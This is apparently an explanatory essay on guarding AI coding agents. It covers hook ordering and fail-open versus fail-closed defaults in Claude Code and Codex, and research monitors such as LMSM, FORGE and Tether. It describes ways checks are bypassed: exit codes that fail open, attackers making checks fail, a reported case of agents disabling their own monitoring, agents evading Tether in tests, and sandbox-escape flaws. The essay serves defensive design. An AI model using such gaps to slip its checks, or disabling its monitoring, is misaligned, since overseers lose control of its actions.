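When several hooks match a tool call, Claude Code runs them in parallel, waits for all to finish, and applies the most restrictive answer. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* gives the order as deny, defer, ask, allow. "Defer" pauses an automated run so the program that started it can get an answer from someone. If a company's hook allows a commit and a project's hook returns "ask", Claude Code asks the user, with a label showing whether the question came from a settings file, a plugin or a skill.

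Codex starts all matching command hooks at the same time, so one hook can't stop another from starting. When Codex is about to ask the user for permission, it runs its approval hooks first. According to OpenAI's documentation, a denial from any of these hooks overrides the others. If none of them denies the request, a single "allow" is enough to skip the prompt. If no hook decides, the user gets the usual prompt.

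A denial doesn't undo what other hooks have done. In Anthropic's example, one hook logs every command and another denies `rm -rf`. If Claude Code tries to run `rm -rf`, the second hook blocks the command but the first still logs it. This is useful for a log, but less useful when a hook announces a deployment to the whole team before another hook denies it. Linux has the opposite problem, because a module can't record an attempt that an earlier module refused.

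Letting any module's denial block a request is a cautious rule, and it prevents a project's hook from loosening a company's policy. But mistaken refusals add up. If five modules each wrongly refuse 2% of requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly refuse almost 10%. A project also can't make a justified exception on its own, because the company has to write it into the company's module.

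### When the order doesn't matter

With pure yes-or-no checks, the order of the modules has no effect on the verdict. Write *c*₁(*x*) for the first module's answer to request *x*, with 1 for allow and 0 for deny, and do the same for the others. The request may proceed if

*c*₁(*x*) × *c*₂(*x*) × … × *c*ₙ(*x*) = 1.

Hooks in Claude Code have four possible answers, which can be numbered from 1 for allow to 4 for deny. When several hooks run, the verdict is the answer with the highest number. A single deny therefore overrides every other answer, and the order of the hooks doesn't matter.

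This holds only if every module checks the same *x* and no module's result depends on what the others did. A module that allows ten messages an hour might break the second condition. If it counts messages that another module then refuses, the user could reach the limit before sending ten. If the harness runs this module last and stops at the first refusal, the module counts only messages that passed the other checks.

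### When a hook rewrites the request

Hooks in Claude Code and Codex can also replace a tool call's inputs, which breaks the first condition. Suppose a company has two hooks on the tool that sends messages. Hook A denies any message over 200 characters. Hook B adds a 50-character notice that an AI wrote the message. The agent tries to send a 180-character message.

If A runs first, it checks 180 characters and allows the message. B adds the notice, and the harness sends 230 characters. If B runs first, A checks 230 characters and denies the message.

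Let *r*(*x*) be the message after B has added the notice. A computes *c*(*x*) if it runs first and *c*(*r*(*x*)) if it runs second. The results agree for messages of up to 150 characters, which pass either way, and for those over 200, which fail either way. If the message has 151 to 200 characters, A allows it when A runs first and denies it when A runs second. The rule that any denial wins can't help when A runs first, because no hook has denied the message.

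Claude Code runs A and B in parallel. Both start with the 180-character message, so A allows it, B returns the longer version, and the harness sends 230 characters. The order in which the hooks are listed doesn't affect the result, but only because A checks the original message instead of the one the harness sends.

Interceptors, a draft extension to MCP, use separate modules to check and change messages. The working group's charter still lists the extension's acceptance as a goal. Validators accept or reject a message, and mutators change it. *Interceptors for MCP* (Degiorgio and Chan, 2026) specifies that a sender runs mutators and then validators before sending a message, while a receiver runs validators and then mutators before processing it. Validators run in parallel, and mutators run in sequence, each starting from the previous one's output.

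This places the validators next to the boundary between the two systems. A sender checks what is about to leave, and a receiver checks what has arrived before changing it. The example can therefore end in two ways under the same standard. With both modules on the agent's side, the message grows to 230 characters and the validator rejects it. With both on the server's side, the validator accepts the message at 180 characters and the server processes 230. Whoever installs A has to know whether the limit is meant for what the server receives or for what it finally posts.

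Mozilla.ai's mcpd, a program that sits between agents and their tools, runs its plugins in another fixed order. *mcpd Plugins* lists seven categories, and only "content" plugins may change a message. They run sixth, right after "validation" plugins, so a length check in the validation category would also run before the notice is added.

| Arrangement | Length that A checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
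| A, then B | 180 | 230 characters go out |
| B, then A | 230 | Denied |
| Claude Code, hooks in parallel | 180 | 230 characters go out, unless a later check stops them |
| MCP interceptors on the sender's side | 230 | Denied |
| MCP interceptors on the receiver's side | 180 | The server processes 230 characters |
| mcpd, with A as validation and B as content | 180 | 230 characters go out |

### Two hooks that both rewrite

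The result is less predictable when two hooks change the same request. In Claude Code, the change from the last hook to finish takes effect. Suppose hook C removes customers' phone numbers from messages while hook B adds its notice, and each starts from the original message. If B finishes last, its version replaces C's, and the message goes out with both the notice and the phone number. The next message might go out with neither if C finishes last. Anthropic warns users not to have more than one hook modify the same tool's input, but the company using the agent and the security product's vendor may not know about each other's hooks.

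Running the mutators in sequence solves this problem, because C would receive the message with B's notice already in it, or the other way round, but it requires a rule about which one runs first. In pkg.go.dev's *chain* (2026), the documentation of an early version of interceptors in Go, each mutator has a priority number. The lowest number runs first, and mutators with the same number run in alphabetical order. Renaming a module could therefore change the result. Still, the same set of modules always runs in the same order, so a team can test the combination.

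### What the core has to decide

Code inside A, B or C can't solve these problems, because it controls only its own module. The core runtime, here the harness, has to determine which version of the request each module receives, in what order the rewriting hooks run, and when changes must stop.

For outgoing messages, the MCP sender's order is probably the best starting point, because all the rewriting happens first and every check then applies to the final text. But some checks need the original text. If C has already removed a password from a message, a security product that runs afterwards can't detect that the agent tried to send it. Running the checks both before and after the rewriting would cover both needs, but running them twice is expensive for hooks that call a language model.

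The harness shouldn't repeat the rewriting in the same way, because B would add its notice again each time, and the message would grow from 230 characters to 280 and beyond.

Claude Code partly does this in auto mode. Its classifier reviews the input the model wrote, not the input a hook returned, so Claude Code can deny a call that a hook has changed. The model can then submit the changed version as a new call. If it repeats that version exactly, the hooks run again and can still deny it, but Claude Code ignores any further changes they make. In the example, A would now receive 230 characters and deny the message. In some sessions, however, certain hooks can change shell commands and file edits without this second review.

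Codex avoids the problem by not letting approval hooks rewrite requests. If a hook returns a changed input, Codex treats the request as denied. A harness that separated decisions from rewriting could run all its deciding hooks in parallel, because checks that don't change the request lead to the same verdict in any order.

If a person has to approve the message, the rewriting must also happen before the approval, or the person will have approved a different text from the one sent. Somebody also has to decide the order in which the modules run. Linux lets whoever builds or starts the kernel choose most of the order, and reserves a few positions for modules that need them. An employer might similarly want its own checks to run after a project's hooks have made their changes.

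The agent can get stuck even when the modules run in a good order. It wrote 180 characters, but the notice adds 50, so A refuses the text for exceeding its limit of 200. A's author doesn't know about the notice, so couldn't write a refusal telling the agent to cut 30 characters. The harness has both versions of the text and could include them in the refusal.

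## What happens when a check crashes, slows down or is switched off

Sometimes a harness gets no result from a hook because the hook's script has a bug, its server is down or somebody has removed it. A check is fail-open if the action goes ahead when the check breaks, and fail-closed if the action stops. Electronic door locks involve the same choice, since in a power cut a fire exit should unlock and a bank vault should stay locked.

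A hook script that fails to start can't block an action, so the code that calls it has to determine whether the action goes ahead. Even a team that relies entirely on hooks therefore depends on the core runtime, here the harness, to handle this failure safely.

### Exit codes in Claude Code

Suppose a company wants to stop its agents from publishing code that nobody has reviewed, and registers a script for Claude Code to run before every Bash command. When the script ends, it returns a number called an exit code. By Unix convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure, most often 1. Anthropic gives the codes more specific meanings for pre-tool hooks:

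- With 0, Claude Code applies any decision the script printed. If there is none, the call goes on to the next check.
- With 2, Claude Code blocks the call, even if the script also printed an approval.
- With any other code, including 1, Claude Code shows the user an error notice and lets the call go on, unless the script also printed a valid decision.

A script that exits with 1 to refuse `git push` therefore doesn't stop it. Experienced Unix programmers can easily make this mistake, and Anthropic tells people writing policy hooks to use 2. Not treating 1 as a refusal probably spares users some trouble, because Python and Node programs also exit with 1 when they crash. If 1 meant "refuse", a bug in a hook that only keeps a log would stop the agent from working.

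Hooks that run as web services have a similar problem. A web server usually refuses a request by returning status 403, but Claude Code treats any status outside the 200s as a broken hook and lets the call proceed. To deny a call, the service has to return a status in the 200s and put the denial in the body of its response.

Since version 2.1.295, users have been able to reverse the default by setting `onFailure` to "block" on a command or HTTP hook:

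| What happens to the pre-tool hook | By default | With `onFailure` set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| The script exits with 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The script crashes or exits with 1, without printing a decision | Goes to the next check | Blocked |
| The script file is missing | Goes to the next check | Blocked |
| The hook prints invalid JSON | Goes to the next check | Blocked |
| The hook reaches its time limit | Goes to the next check | Blocked |
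| The web service is down or returns an error | Goes to the next check | Blocked |
| Nobody registered the hook | Goes to the next check | The setting doesn't exist either |

If the company also has a permission rule against `git push`, that rule still blocks the command when the script is broken. But a rule that only a hook can enforce, such as allowing a commit only after the tests have passed, has no such backup.

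The setting doesn't catch every malformed answer. If a command hook exits with 0 and prints ordinary text instead of JSON, Claude Code treats the output as no decision. It can therefore miss a valid denial if the user's shell configuration prints a line before it. The safest way to find such faults is to break the hook on purpose. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls` while the script file is missing. Claude Code should then block the command.

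A hook may also fail to run even though its configuration looks fine. Skills, which are packaged instructions for the agent, can include their own hooks, but any one source can add at most 1,024. A skill that would exceed this limit runs without any of its hooks, and the user has to search the debug log to find out why. According to OpenAI's documentation from before the August 2026 releases, Codex accepted hooks that consisted of a prompt or a subagent but then skipped them.

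### The default depends on the hook

In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on Claude Code, hooks are functions in the developer's own program. If a pre-tool function times out, the SDK blocks the tool call, but if the function crashes, the call goes ahead unless the developer has set `onFailure`. The SDK also blocks a user's prompt when the function checking it times out because, Anthropic explains, that function may be "a policy gate that must not fail open". The same reasoning seems to apply to a function that crashes.

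According to Anthropic's documentation, if a developer using the SDK asks for failures to block but the installed version of Claude Code doesn't support this, the session fails at startup and sends nothing to the model, so the developer learns of the problem before the agent acts.

Other software on the machine can also affect whether a failed hook blocks the call. On Windows, some command hooks do so only while Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a Unix-style shell. If someone later installs Git for Windows, the same hooks start failing open. Setting `onFailure` explicitly avoids this.

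According to the same pre-August OpenAI documentation, Codex also didn't support "ask", a response that pre-tool hooks in Claude Code can use to request human review. If a hook returned "ask", Codex marked the hook as failed, reported the error and continued with the tool call. A team that copied its hook from Claude Code could therefore have let tool calls run without the review it intended. Codex was stricter with approval hooks, and denied a request if the hook returned a field reserved for future use.

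### Two published defaults

AARTS, a draft standard from the security company Gen, and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) both describe how a harness should consult a separate security engine, but they make opposite choices about what happens when that engine fails. Under AARTS, if the engine crashes or times out, the harness allows the action and logs the failure (Křoustek, 2026, *Introducing AARTS*). Křoustek calls this the right default for developer tools, where latency matters, but expects businesses to reconsider it. Gen says the trade-off is intentional and that security infrastructure must be predictable.

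Denying every action when the engine fails is as predictable as allowing every action, so predictability isn't a reason to prefer either. Latency is a better reason to allow actions, but it applies mainly when the engine is slow. When the engine has crashed, the main drawback of failing closed is that developers can't use their agents until somebody repairs it.

If an AARTS engine returns "ask" and the harness has no way to ask a user, the harness denies the action. An uncertain verdict therefore stops an unattended agent, but an engine crash doesn't. Křoustek acknowledges that this may discourage the use of "ask" altogether.

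Under Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a runtime error results in a denial with a reserved reason code, so an administrator can tell a broken engine from an ordinary refusal. The harness must also block the action if the policy calls for a person's approval and no approval system is available. The failure rules also apply to the evidence behind a decision, which might come from a classifier or a language model acting as judge. An outage in any of these services can therefore stop the agent, and the risk grows with each one a policy consults.

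Microsoft's reason is that systems that allow actions on error "create exploitable failure modes". *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), its draft specification for a related policy engine, gives this reason and tells implementers never to change the default. An attacker can get past a fail-open check by making it fail. Where someone might attack the agent, this argument is stronger than the one from latency, because accidental failures are rare and usually affect harmless actions, while an attacker can choose when the check fails.

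"Fail-closed" covers less than the term suggests. In the same draft, an error while loading a policy leads to a denial, but the engine must allow the action if no policy is loaded, and it also allows it by default if a policy exists but none of its rules match. A damaged policy file could therefore stop all work, while a missing one could go unnoticed. The draft is less clear about outside policy services. It lists errors in communicating with them among the faults that must lead to a denial, but it also has the engine skip any service that returns an error and apply the default action if they all do.

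Using the same failure default for every check is probably a mistake. Code that breaks house style can be tidied later if a style hook fails open, but when a hook that guards customer data fails open, the result may be impossible to undo and would do more harm than an hour of blocked work. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents an adapter that lets operators choose whether an error stops the program, denies the action or lets it proceed. Claude Code's `onFailure` goes further and lets them choose separately for each hook.

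### Who can switch a check off

Claude Code users can disable their own hooks with one setting, `disableAllHooks`. It disables managed hooks, which an administrator deploys, only if the administrator sets it. Codex users can't disable managed hooks from the hook menu either, and an administrator can keep hooks on for users who have turned the feature off. But Codex doesn't distribute the scripts that managed hooks run. The company using Codex has to install and update them separately, so a laptop could have the right configuration and an outdated script.

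Managed hooks are only as secure as the place where the company stores them. Anyone with administrator rights on a laptop can edit a settings file stored there, though Anthropic notes that companies can use device-management software to restore the file on a schedule. Settings delivered from Anthropic's servers are harder to change, because an edit to the local copy lasts only until the next successful download. In an interactive session, however, the developer must accept a new hook delivered this way before it takes effect. Cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts don't read the laptop's file, and none of these settings apply if the developer switches to another company's agent.

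A mistake by the administrator can also remove a check. Claude Code's response depends on the kind of mistake:

- If the managed settings file isn't valid JSON, Claude Code refuses to start.
- If the file is missing, Claude Code starts without it.
- If the operating system denies access to the file and no other administrator's source supplies a policy, Claude Code starts without that file's policies and records the failure in its status report.
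- If a list of denied actions is unreadable, Claude Code also ignores the list of allowed actions beside it, so that the permissions never apply without their restrictions.

For many on-off settings, Claude Code replaces an unreadable value with the most restrictive one. Anthropic made an exception for `disableAllHooks`, because "true" looks like the strict value but would also unload a company's own hooks. Claude Code also ignores an invalid minimum version number, because failing closed could lock out every developer over a typo.

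Codex's trust review helps protect users from malicious hooks, but it can also leave a safety check switched off. If a team fixes a bug in its safety script's configuration, the check is off on each machine until its user approves the new version. Managed hooks avoid this gap because Codex trusts them automatically.

The agent itself may disable a check. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. A check therefore needs protection from the agent it supervises as well as from outsiders. AARTS includes a narrower safeguard for plugins. Its security engine can have the harness remove the hooks from a skill before loading it, so that the skill can't use them to disable the engine.

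### What Linux does when a module is missing

In LSM's 2002 design, each module's own policy decided whether an administrator could unload it. When a module was unloaded, the kernel restored the hooks' default functions. These ignored any labels the module had left on files and processes, so Wright and colleagues didn't expect careless cleanup to compromise the system.

Removing a module therefore took away its extra restrictions and left the ordinary file permissions in place. An agent's permission rules and sandbox can provide a similar fallback when a hook is missing, but only if someone has configured them to cover the same actions.

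In later kernels, the framework no longer lets modules unregister their hooks and SELinux can no longer be disabled at runtime, so an administrator who wants to turn off a major module generally has to restart the machine with different boot options. Most agent hooks are far easier to remove, since many are entries in a file that Claude Code rereads while it is running.

The kernel is also stricter about error codes. Any error from a module stops the operation, so the module's author doesn't have to remember a special refusal code. Because the module is part of the kernel, the kernel doesn't have to start a separate program or wait for a server. But a bug in a module can crash the whole machine, which was one of Ott's objections to LSM. A crashed hook script usually affects only one check.

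### What each check costs

In the second half of the 2002 paper, Wright and colleagues measured how much time the hooks take. On a four-processor machine, opening and closing a file took 7.13 microseconds with LSM and the capabilities module, 2.7% longer than the 6.94 microseconds it took without them. Deleting an empty file took 3.1% longer. Some operations were faster with LSM, which they attributed to experimental error, so the smallest differences don't mean much.

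In the web server test, leaving out the hooks attached to Linux's packet filter cut the loss to between 1 and 2%. A few badly placed hooks can account for most of a framework's overhead.

Kernel developers later reduced the overhead further with static calls, which put the address of each module's function directly into the kernel's code. Previously, the kernel had to look up the address when it reached a hook. Handa (2024), in *Yet another vision of Linux security*, thought this change might make the overhead negligible and allow developers to add more hooks. However, static calls require whoever builds the kernel to fix the set of possible modules in advance.

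Handa worried about antivirus makers, whose customers often lack the resources to maintain SELinux or AppArmor rules. Linux distributors won't build these companies' code into their kernels because of the support it would need. Handa predicted that people would invent a separate set of hooks or use unofficial methods such as rewriting kernel data that is supposed to be read-only. If so, making the official hooks faster and more rigid could have encouraged some security vendors to work around them.

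A check on the same machine takes almost no time compared with the model. Microsoft (2026) reports that its policy engine makes 99% of its decisions in under 0.1 milliseconds, and ActPlane's kernel checks added only a few percent to an agent's running time. Speed is therefore a weak reason to let a local check fail open.

A check that calls a remote service or another language model can add minutes to a session. If each check takes two seconds and the agent makes 200 tool calls, the checks add almost seven minutes. If the service stops responding, both Claude Code and Codex wait up to 600 seconds by default for a command hook, so a single tool call could hang for ten minutes, whether the failed check then allows the call or blocks it.

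The obvious remedy is a shorter time limit, say five seconds, but then a slow answer counts as a failure. If the service misses the limit on a fraction *f* of calls, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With a failure rate *f* of 1% and 200 calls per session, 87% of sessions have at least one failure, and the average is two. If the check fails closed, developers see the agent refused for no good reason in most sessions, and they will probably ask for the check to fail open. Failing open stops the complaints but lets an average of two calls per session go ahead unchecked. The failures are also likely to cluster when the service is busiest.

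An operator can relieve much of this pressure by splitting the check in two. A small local script can cover the few irreversible actions and fail closed, while the remote service reviews everything else and fails open. Claude Code already supports this, because each hook can have its own `onFailure` setting and a denial from either hook blocks the call.

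## Designs that build in the checkpoint and keep the policy replaceable

Linux Security Modules (LSM) put a replaceable policy behind a built-in checkpoint, but since Linux 2.6.24 only people who build a kernel have been able to add modules to it. Two later additions to Linux let others supply policies without moving the hooks. Several systems that researchers and companies released in 2026 separate the checkpoint from the policy in a similar way, and one is named after LSM.

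### BPF LSM and Landlock

BPF lets people run small programs inside the Linux kernel without rebuilding it. With BPF LSM, which reached the mainline kernel in 2020, an administrator can attach one of these programs to an existing LSM hook. A kernel component called the verifier first rejects any program that might never finish or might corrupt the kernel's memory. Each time the kernel reaches the hook, it passes the program the same objects that other modules receive. The program returns zero to allow the operation or an error code to refuse it.

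An administrator can therefore load new decision code into a running kernel and remove it again, and ActPlane uses this method to block agents' actions. The hooks and the information they pass on stay fixed, and a BPF program can't overrule another module's refusal. The verifier reduces the risk of the crashes that worried Ott, but it doesn't assess the policy, so it accepts a program that allows everything.

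Landlock, which followed in 2021, doesn't need an administrator. A program specifies which kinds of access to restrict, such as writing to files, and lists the directories where they should still be allowed. The kernel then refuses those kinds of access everywhere else, to the program and to any process it starts afterwards. The program can add restrictions later but can't remove any. A harness can use this to restrict a process just before the process runs a command, and the command can't lift the limits.

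Linux can offer Landlock to every program because a program can restrict only itself and the processes it starts. But Landlock supports only certain kinds of restrictions. The first version covered files, and later versions added TCP connections and a few other operations. A developer who needs to restrict anything else has to wait for a new kernel version.

### Language Model Security Modules

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies LSM's design to the text a model writes. Its system, LMSM, runs inside the software that serves a model to many users at once.

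As a model generates text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany harmful content. The simplest tool for detecting them is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders break the activations into features, many of which each respond to a single concept.

Until now, each defence built on such a detector has needed its own code for acting on the result, much as each Linux security project in 2001 had its own kernel patch. LMSM provides shared code for this. A detector plugs in as a backend, which turns activations into named numbers. The operator's policy specifies which numbers to test, when to test them, and whether to refuse the request or cut it off. As with most LSM hooks, a rule can add restrictions but not remove them.

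The shared code has three duties:

- **Tie evidence to the right request.** A server processes many requests together, and a request's position in the batch changes as others finish. LMSM stores evidence under the request's identifier and gives each new request an empty record.
- **Run the declared checks.** Servers save time by replaying recorded computations and reusing earlier results, which can cause a detector not to run. LMSM refuses to start if the server can't supply what the policy needs. It then records, for each request, whether every check took place.
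- **Release output only as the checks allow.** LMSM holds the response until the model has finished. If a check failed to run, the user gets a fixed refusal. If the answer ended before a check was due, LMSM follows whatever the policy specifies for that case.

To test the first duty, Zhang and colleagues stored evidence by batch position instead and stopped clearing it between requests. Although the detectors and rules were unchanged, one policy changed 904 of its 1,704 decisions and released 878 responses that it had previously refused. A second policy, which used LMSM's records of which checks had run, refused the affected requests. With normal tracking, they found no mix-ups in 37,488 requests.

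The main test of effectiveness used probes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and ran the check once, after 64 tokens (pieces of words). On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of requests that got a harmful response fell from 39.4% to 3.3%. Wrong refusals on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The absolute figures depend on how the responses are judged, but the reduction was also large with HarmBench's own classifier, which rated 50.1% of responses harmful without the policy and 8.4% with it.

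For checks that read a model's activations, building in the checkpoint is much faster than attaching a hook. With the server's usual optimisations on, every backend kept at least 96% of the throughput the server had without LMSM. The same policy attached through an ordinary Python hook kept only 35 to 49%, because the server could not use compiled execution. LMSM avoids this by putting the step that reads the activations inside the compiled model.

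Zhang and colleagues also explain where the analogy with Linux fails. The kernel isolates itself from ordinary programs, but LMSM isn't isolated from the rest of the serving system, so the operator must trust the server, the model and every backend. A kernel hook runs because it is on the path of the operation, but a server can skip a detector, so LMSM has to check that each one ran. A kernel hook also receives the operation itself, while a detector gives only a statistical signal about what the model is computing. An attacker might find inputs that a detector misses, and the tests didn't cover attackers who adapt in this way.

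The tests also used single requests, without web pages or tool results that could contain an attacker's instructions. LMSM could complement checks on an agent's tool calls but not replace them, because it doesn't control what the harness does with the model's output.

### FORGE, formerly PCAS

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) introduced PCAS, a system that checks agents' actions, in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. They later revised the paper as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* and renamed the system FORGE. Under both names, the system enforces rules written in a Datalog-based language over a graph of an agent's past events, and the two versions of the paper share three case studies. The first version's headline result was that compliance with customer-service policies rose from 48% to 93%, while the revised version mainly compares how many tasks the agents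 completed.

FORGE wraps the functions through which several agent frameworks call tools, along with two common Python libraries for web requests. It records each message, tool call and result, and links it to the earlier events it might depend on. When an agent tries to act, FORGE:

1. pauses the action and waits until the record includes everything that led to it;
2. gives the policy engine facts about the action, the user's identity and the history;
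3. blocks the action if any rule denies it, and otherwise allows it if a rule permits it;
4. applies a default if no rule covers it.

The operator writes the rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. One of the paper's examples is:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule denies an action if it sends something outside the organisation, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. Further rules define an event as "tainted" if it came from an untrusted source or depends on another tainted event. The rule therefore works over any number of steps, including steps by different agents. In a case study with Microsoft's VS Code Copilot Chat, another policy blocks `git push` until security scans have covered every recent edit.

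In a system of five agents that look up drug-safety data, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials when they had only written instructions. In 15 further trials with FORGE, they attempted 40 such requests, and FORGE blocked them all. The final answer was correct in every trial in both sets. On simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, averaged over three models, though one of the three did slightly worse. The gain for retail was about one percentage point. Like ActPlane, FORGE gives the agent a reason when it blocks something.

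FORGE did less well on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Kairos also used. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies there on the same monitor. One, from FIDES, forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The other, their own, checks whether the user asked for the action and where the action's inputs came from. All four agents below also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

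| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A filter on which tools the agent may use | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with its developers' policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Both FORGE policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks with one as with the other. Even with the better policy, it completed a quarter fewer tasks than it could without one. The simple tool filter let through more attacks but left the agent more useful, so some operators might reasonably prefer it.

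### Tether

FORGE can't check actions that bypass the functions it wraps. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) puts the checkpoint at a lower level, where it can observe what a command does. It runs each command on a temporary layer over the user's files, traces the command's requests to the operating system and holds its network traffic at a proxy. It translates what happened into a short list of abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. Tether makes the changes permanent if the policy allows every action on the list. Otherwise it discards them, much as Kairos does with the effects it holds.

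The tracing and the 11 abstract actions are fixed. The operator supplies the rules and the initial labels, which place each file on scales such as public, internal, sensitive and secret. Tether also keeps a label *T* for the most sensitive material the agent has read. On one such scale, the labels change as follows:

- After a read, *T* becomes max(*T*, the file's label).
- After a write, the file's label becomes max(its old label, *T*).
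- After a copy, the new file gets the label of the original, or its folder's label if that is higher. *T* doesn't change, because the agent hasn't read the contents.

In the paper's example, an agent uploads a public status report to GitHub, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a sensitive list of servers over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether now refuses, because the report has become sensitive. A hook that checks only the command's text would have to allow both uploads or block both.

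Tether's policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. If one policy requires another, an action must pass both. Sistla and colleagues proved that no local rule can override a required policy and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the verdict. A company could therefore require its own policy in every project, and no project could loosen it.

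Lean can also check whether a policy does what its author wants. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule test policy. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can bring any into its context. A language model can write these proofs, because Lean rejects any that are wrong.

Tether was tested on recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes with a harmful side task. It was compared with Claude Code's auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 reviewing each action.

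| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode with its default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. It excludes database operations, programs that keep running in the background, and harm that depends on meaning, such as bad code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. A language model can evaluate all of these, so the comparison favours Tether. Sistla and colleagues set each task's labels without using information about the harmful side tasks, but they refined the policy by testing it repeatedly on benchmark runs. A new policy at a new company would therefore probably do worse at first.

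Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 17 involved reads of sensitive files. For example, a search through a whole disk opens every file, so Tether has to treat them all as read by the agent. The prototype's tracing tool is also slow, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it before using the system at scale.

### OpenShell

NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell has a similar division. It runs an agent such as Claude Code in a sandbox, under a policy that the operator writes in a text file. It uses two kernel features, Landlock to limit which files the agent can reach and seccomp to block dangerous system calls. OpenShell locks the rules about files and processes when it creates the sandbox, but the operator can change the rules about network destinations and model providers while the agent is running.

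Each sandbox has a separate supervisor that checks outgoing requests. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can allow a program to read from a service while blocking writes to it, for types of traffic the operator has configured. It also keeps real passwords and keys outside the sandbox and adds them to a request only after the request passes its checks. A tool called the policy prover can show that a policy's permissions stay within a boundary set by the operator, or find a specific action that exceeds that boundary.

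OpenShell's rules are simpler than those of FORGE or Tether. Sistla and colleagues describe them as stateless, meaning a decision doesn't depend on what happened earlier. OpenShell can block or allow uploads to GitHub, but it can't allow them at first and then block them once the report contains the server list. A team that wants such a rule could add it as a hook in Claude Code, which would still run inside the sandbox.

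### Faults in the shared part

If many organisations use the same checkpoint, one fault in it can affect all of them. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), a notice from Croatia's national computer security team, describes a flaw in OpenShell for Linux that could let an attacker escape the sandbox. The flaw has a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) describes a second flaw, with the same score, in the interface that sets up sandboxes. Even an operator with a careful policy would have been exposed to both.

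Tether had faults in its fixed part too. When its developers told an agent to try to get around the monitor, the first version failed to stop 40% of the attempts because its tracing missed some file operations. After two rounds of repairs, no attempts succeeded, though the test had only ten tasks. The Lean proofs couldn't have revealed these gaps because they concern the abstract actions that the policy receives, and even a correct policy can't refuse an action that the tracing misses.

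This is a good reason to keep the shared part small, but a weak reason to choose hooks alone, because a team's hook also depends on shared code in the harness. Mixed designs put more into that shared code, so there is more to get wrong, but a single repair protects every policy that runs on it once operators install the update. For example, each new detector in LMSM gets request tracking without any further work.

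Running more than one layer also limits the damage if one fails. If OpenShell's sandbox fails, Claude Code's permission rules may still refuse a tool call, and if those rules are wrong, the sandbox may still block the resulting write. Two layers protect better if different people maintain them, because those people are less likely to make the same mistake.

### What the operator has to trust

These systems' formal guarantees depend on parts that nobody has proved correct. FORGE guarantees that actions its policy forbids never happen, provided every relevant action reaches the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Tether's guarantees depend on the operating system's kernel, the tracing, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's own compiler and runtime. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, and while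 Tether's policy language may be that small, the whole system isn't.

Where the trusted code runs also matters. FORGE's policy engine is a separate service, but its wrappers run inside the agent's program. OpenShell's supervisor runs outside the agent's process. Futurum's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* recommends that businesses demand this separation from every product that runs agents. Futurum also notes that NVIDIA is positioning OpenShell as a wrapper for all agents, including competitors'. A company that adopted it for everything could switch agents freely but would depend on one supplier for enforcement. Open source code helps because others can inspect and repair it, but most customers would probably still wait for the supplier's updates.

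Another problem with LMSM is that a model's users usually can't inspect the server. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a version that runs the part that releases output in trusted hardware. This could let a provider prove to users which policy each response had passed.

### Good checkpoints with bad policies

A checkpoint enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE can't supply a necessary condition that the policy leaves out. The two FORGE policies on AgentDojo show how much the rules matter, because only the policy changed, not the monitor. Operators can have a language model translate written rules into Datalog, but the model may omit or misread a condition. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend checking that every written requirement has a formal rule and every formal rule has a basis in the text.

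Proof tools can catch some errors in a policy. For example, they can show that secret data never leaves the machine, but only if someone has thought to check for this and has labelled the right files as secret. This takes time even for experts. Sistla and colleagues estimate that the security community took around five years to develop practical SELinux policies.

Mixed designs make such errors easier to fix. In LMSM's tests, a transcoder rule meant to stop the model from reproducing books raised the refusal rate on safe prompts by 7 points. An operator who doesn't need that rule can turn it off in a configuration file without changing the other rules or the checkpoint. If the rule were part of the server's own code, the operator might have to wait for a new version.

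But operators can change only what the fixed part lets a policy express, as AppArmor's developers found with full paths. Similarly, Tether's users can block an agent's access to an entire database, but they can't let the agent read product prices while protecting customer records in the same database. To allow that, Tether's developers would first have to add database operations to its list of abstract actions.

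## Incompatible hook interfaces and the attempts to standardise them

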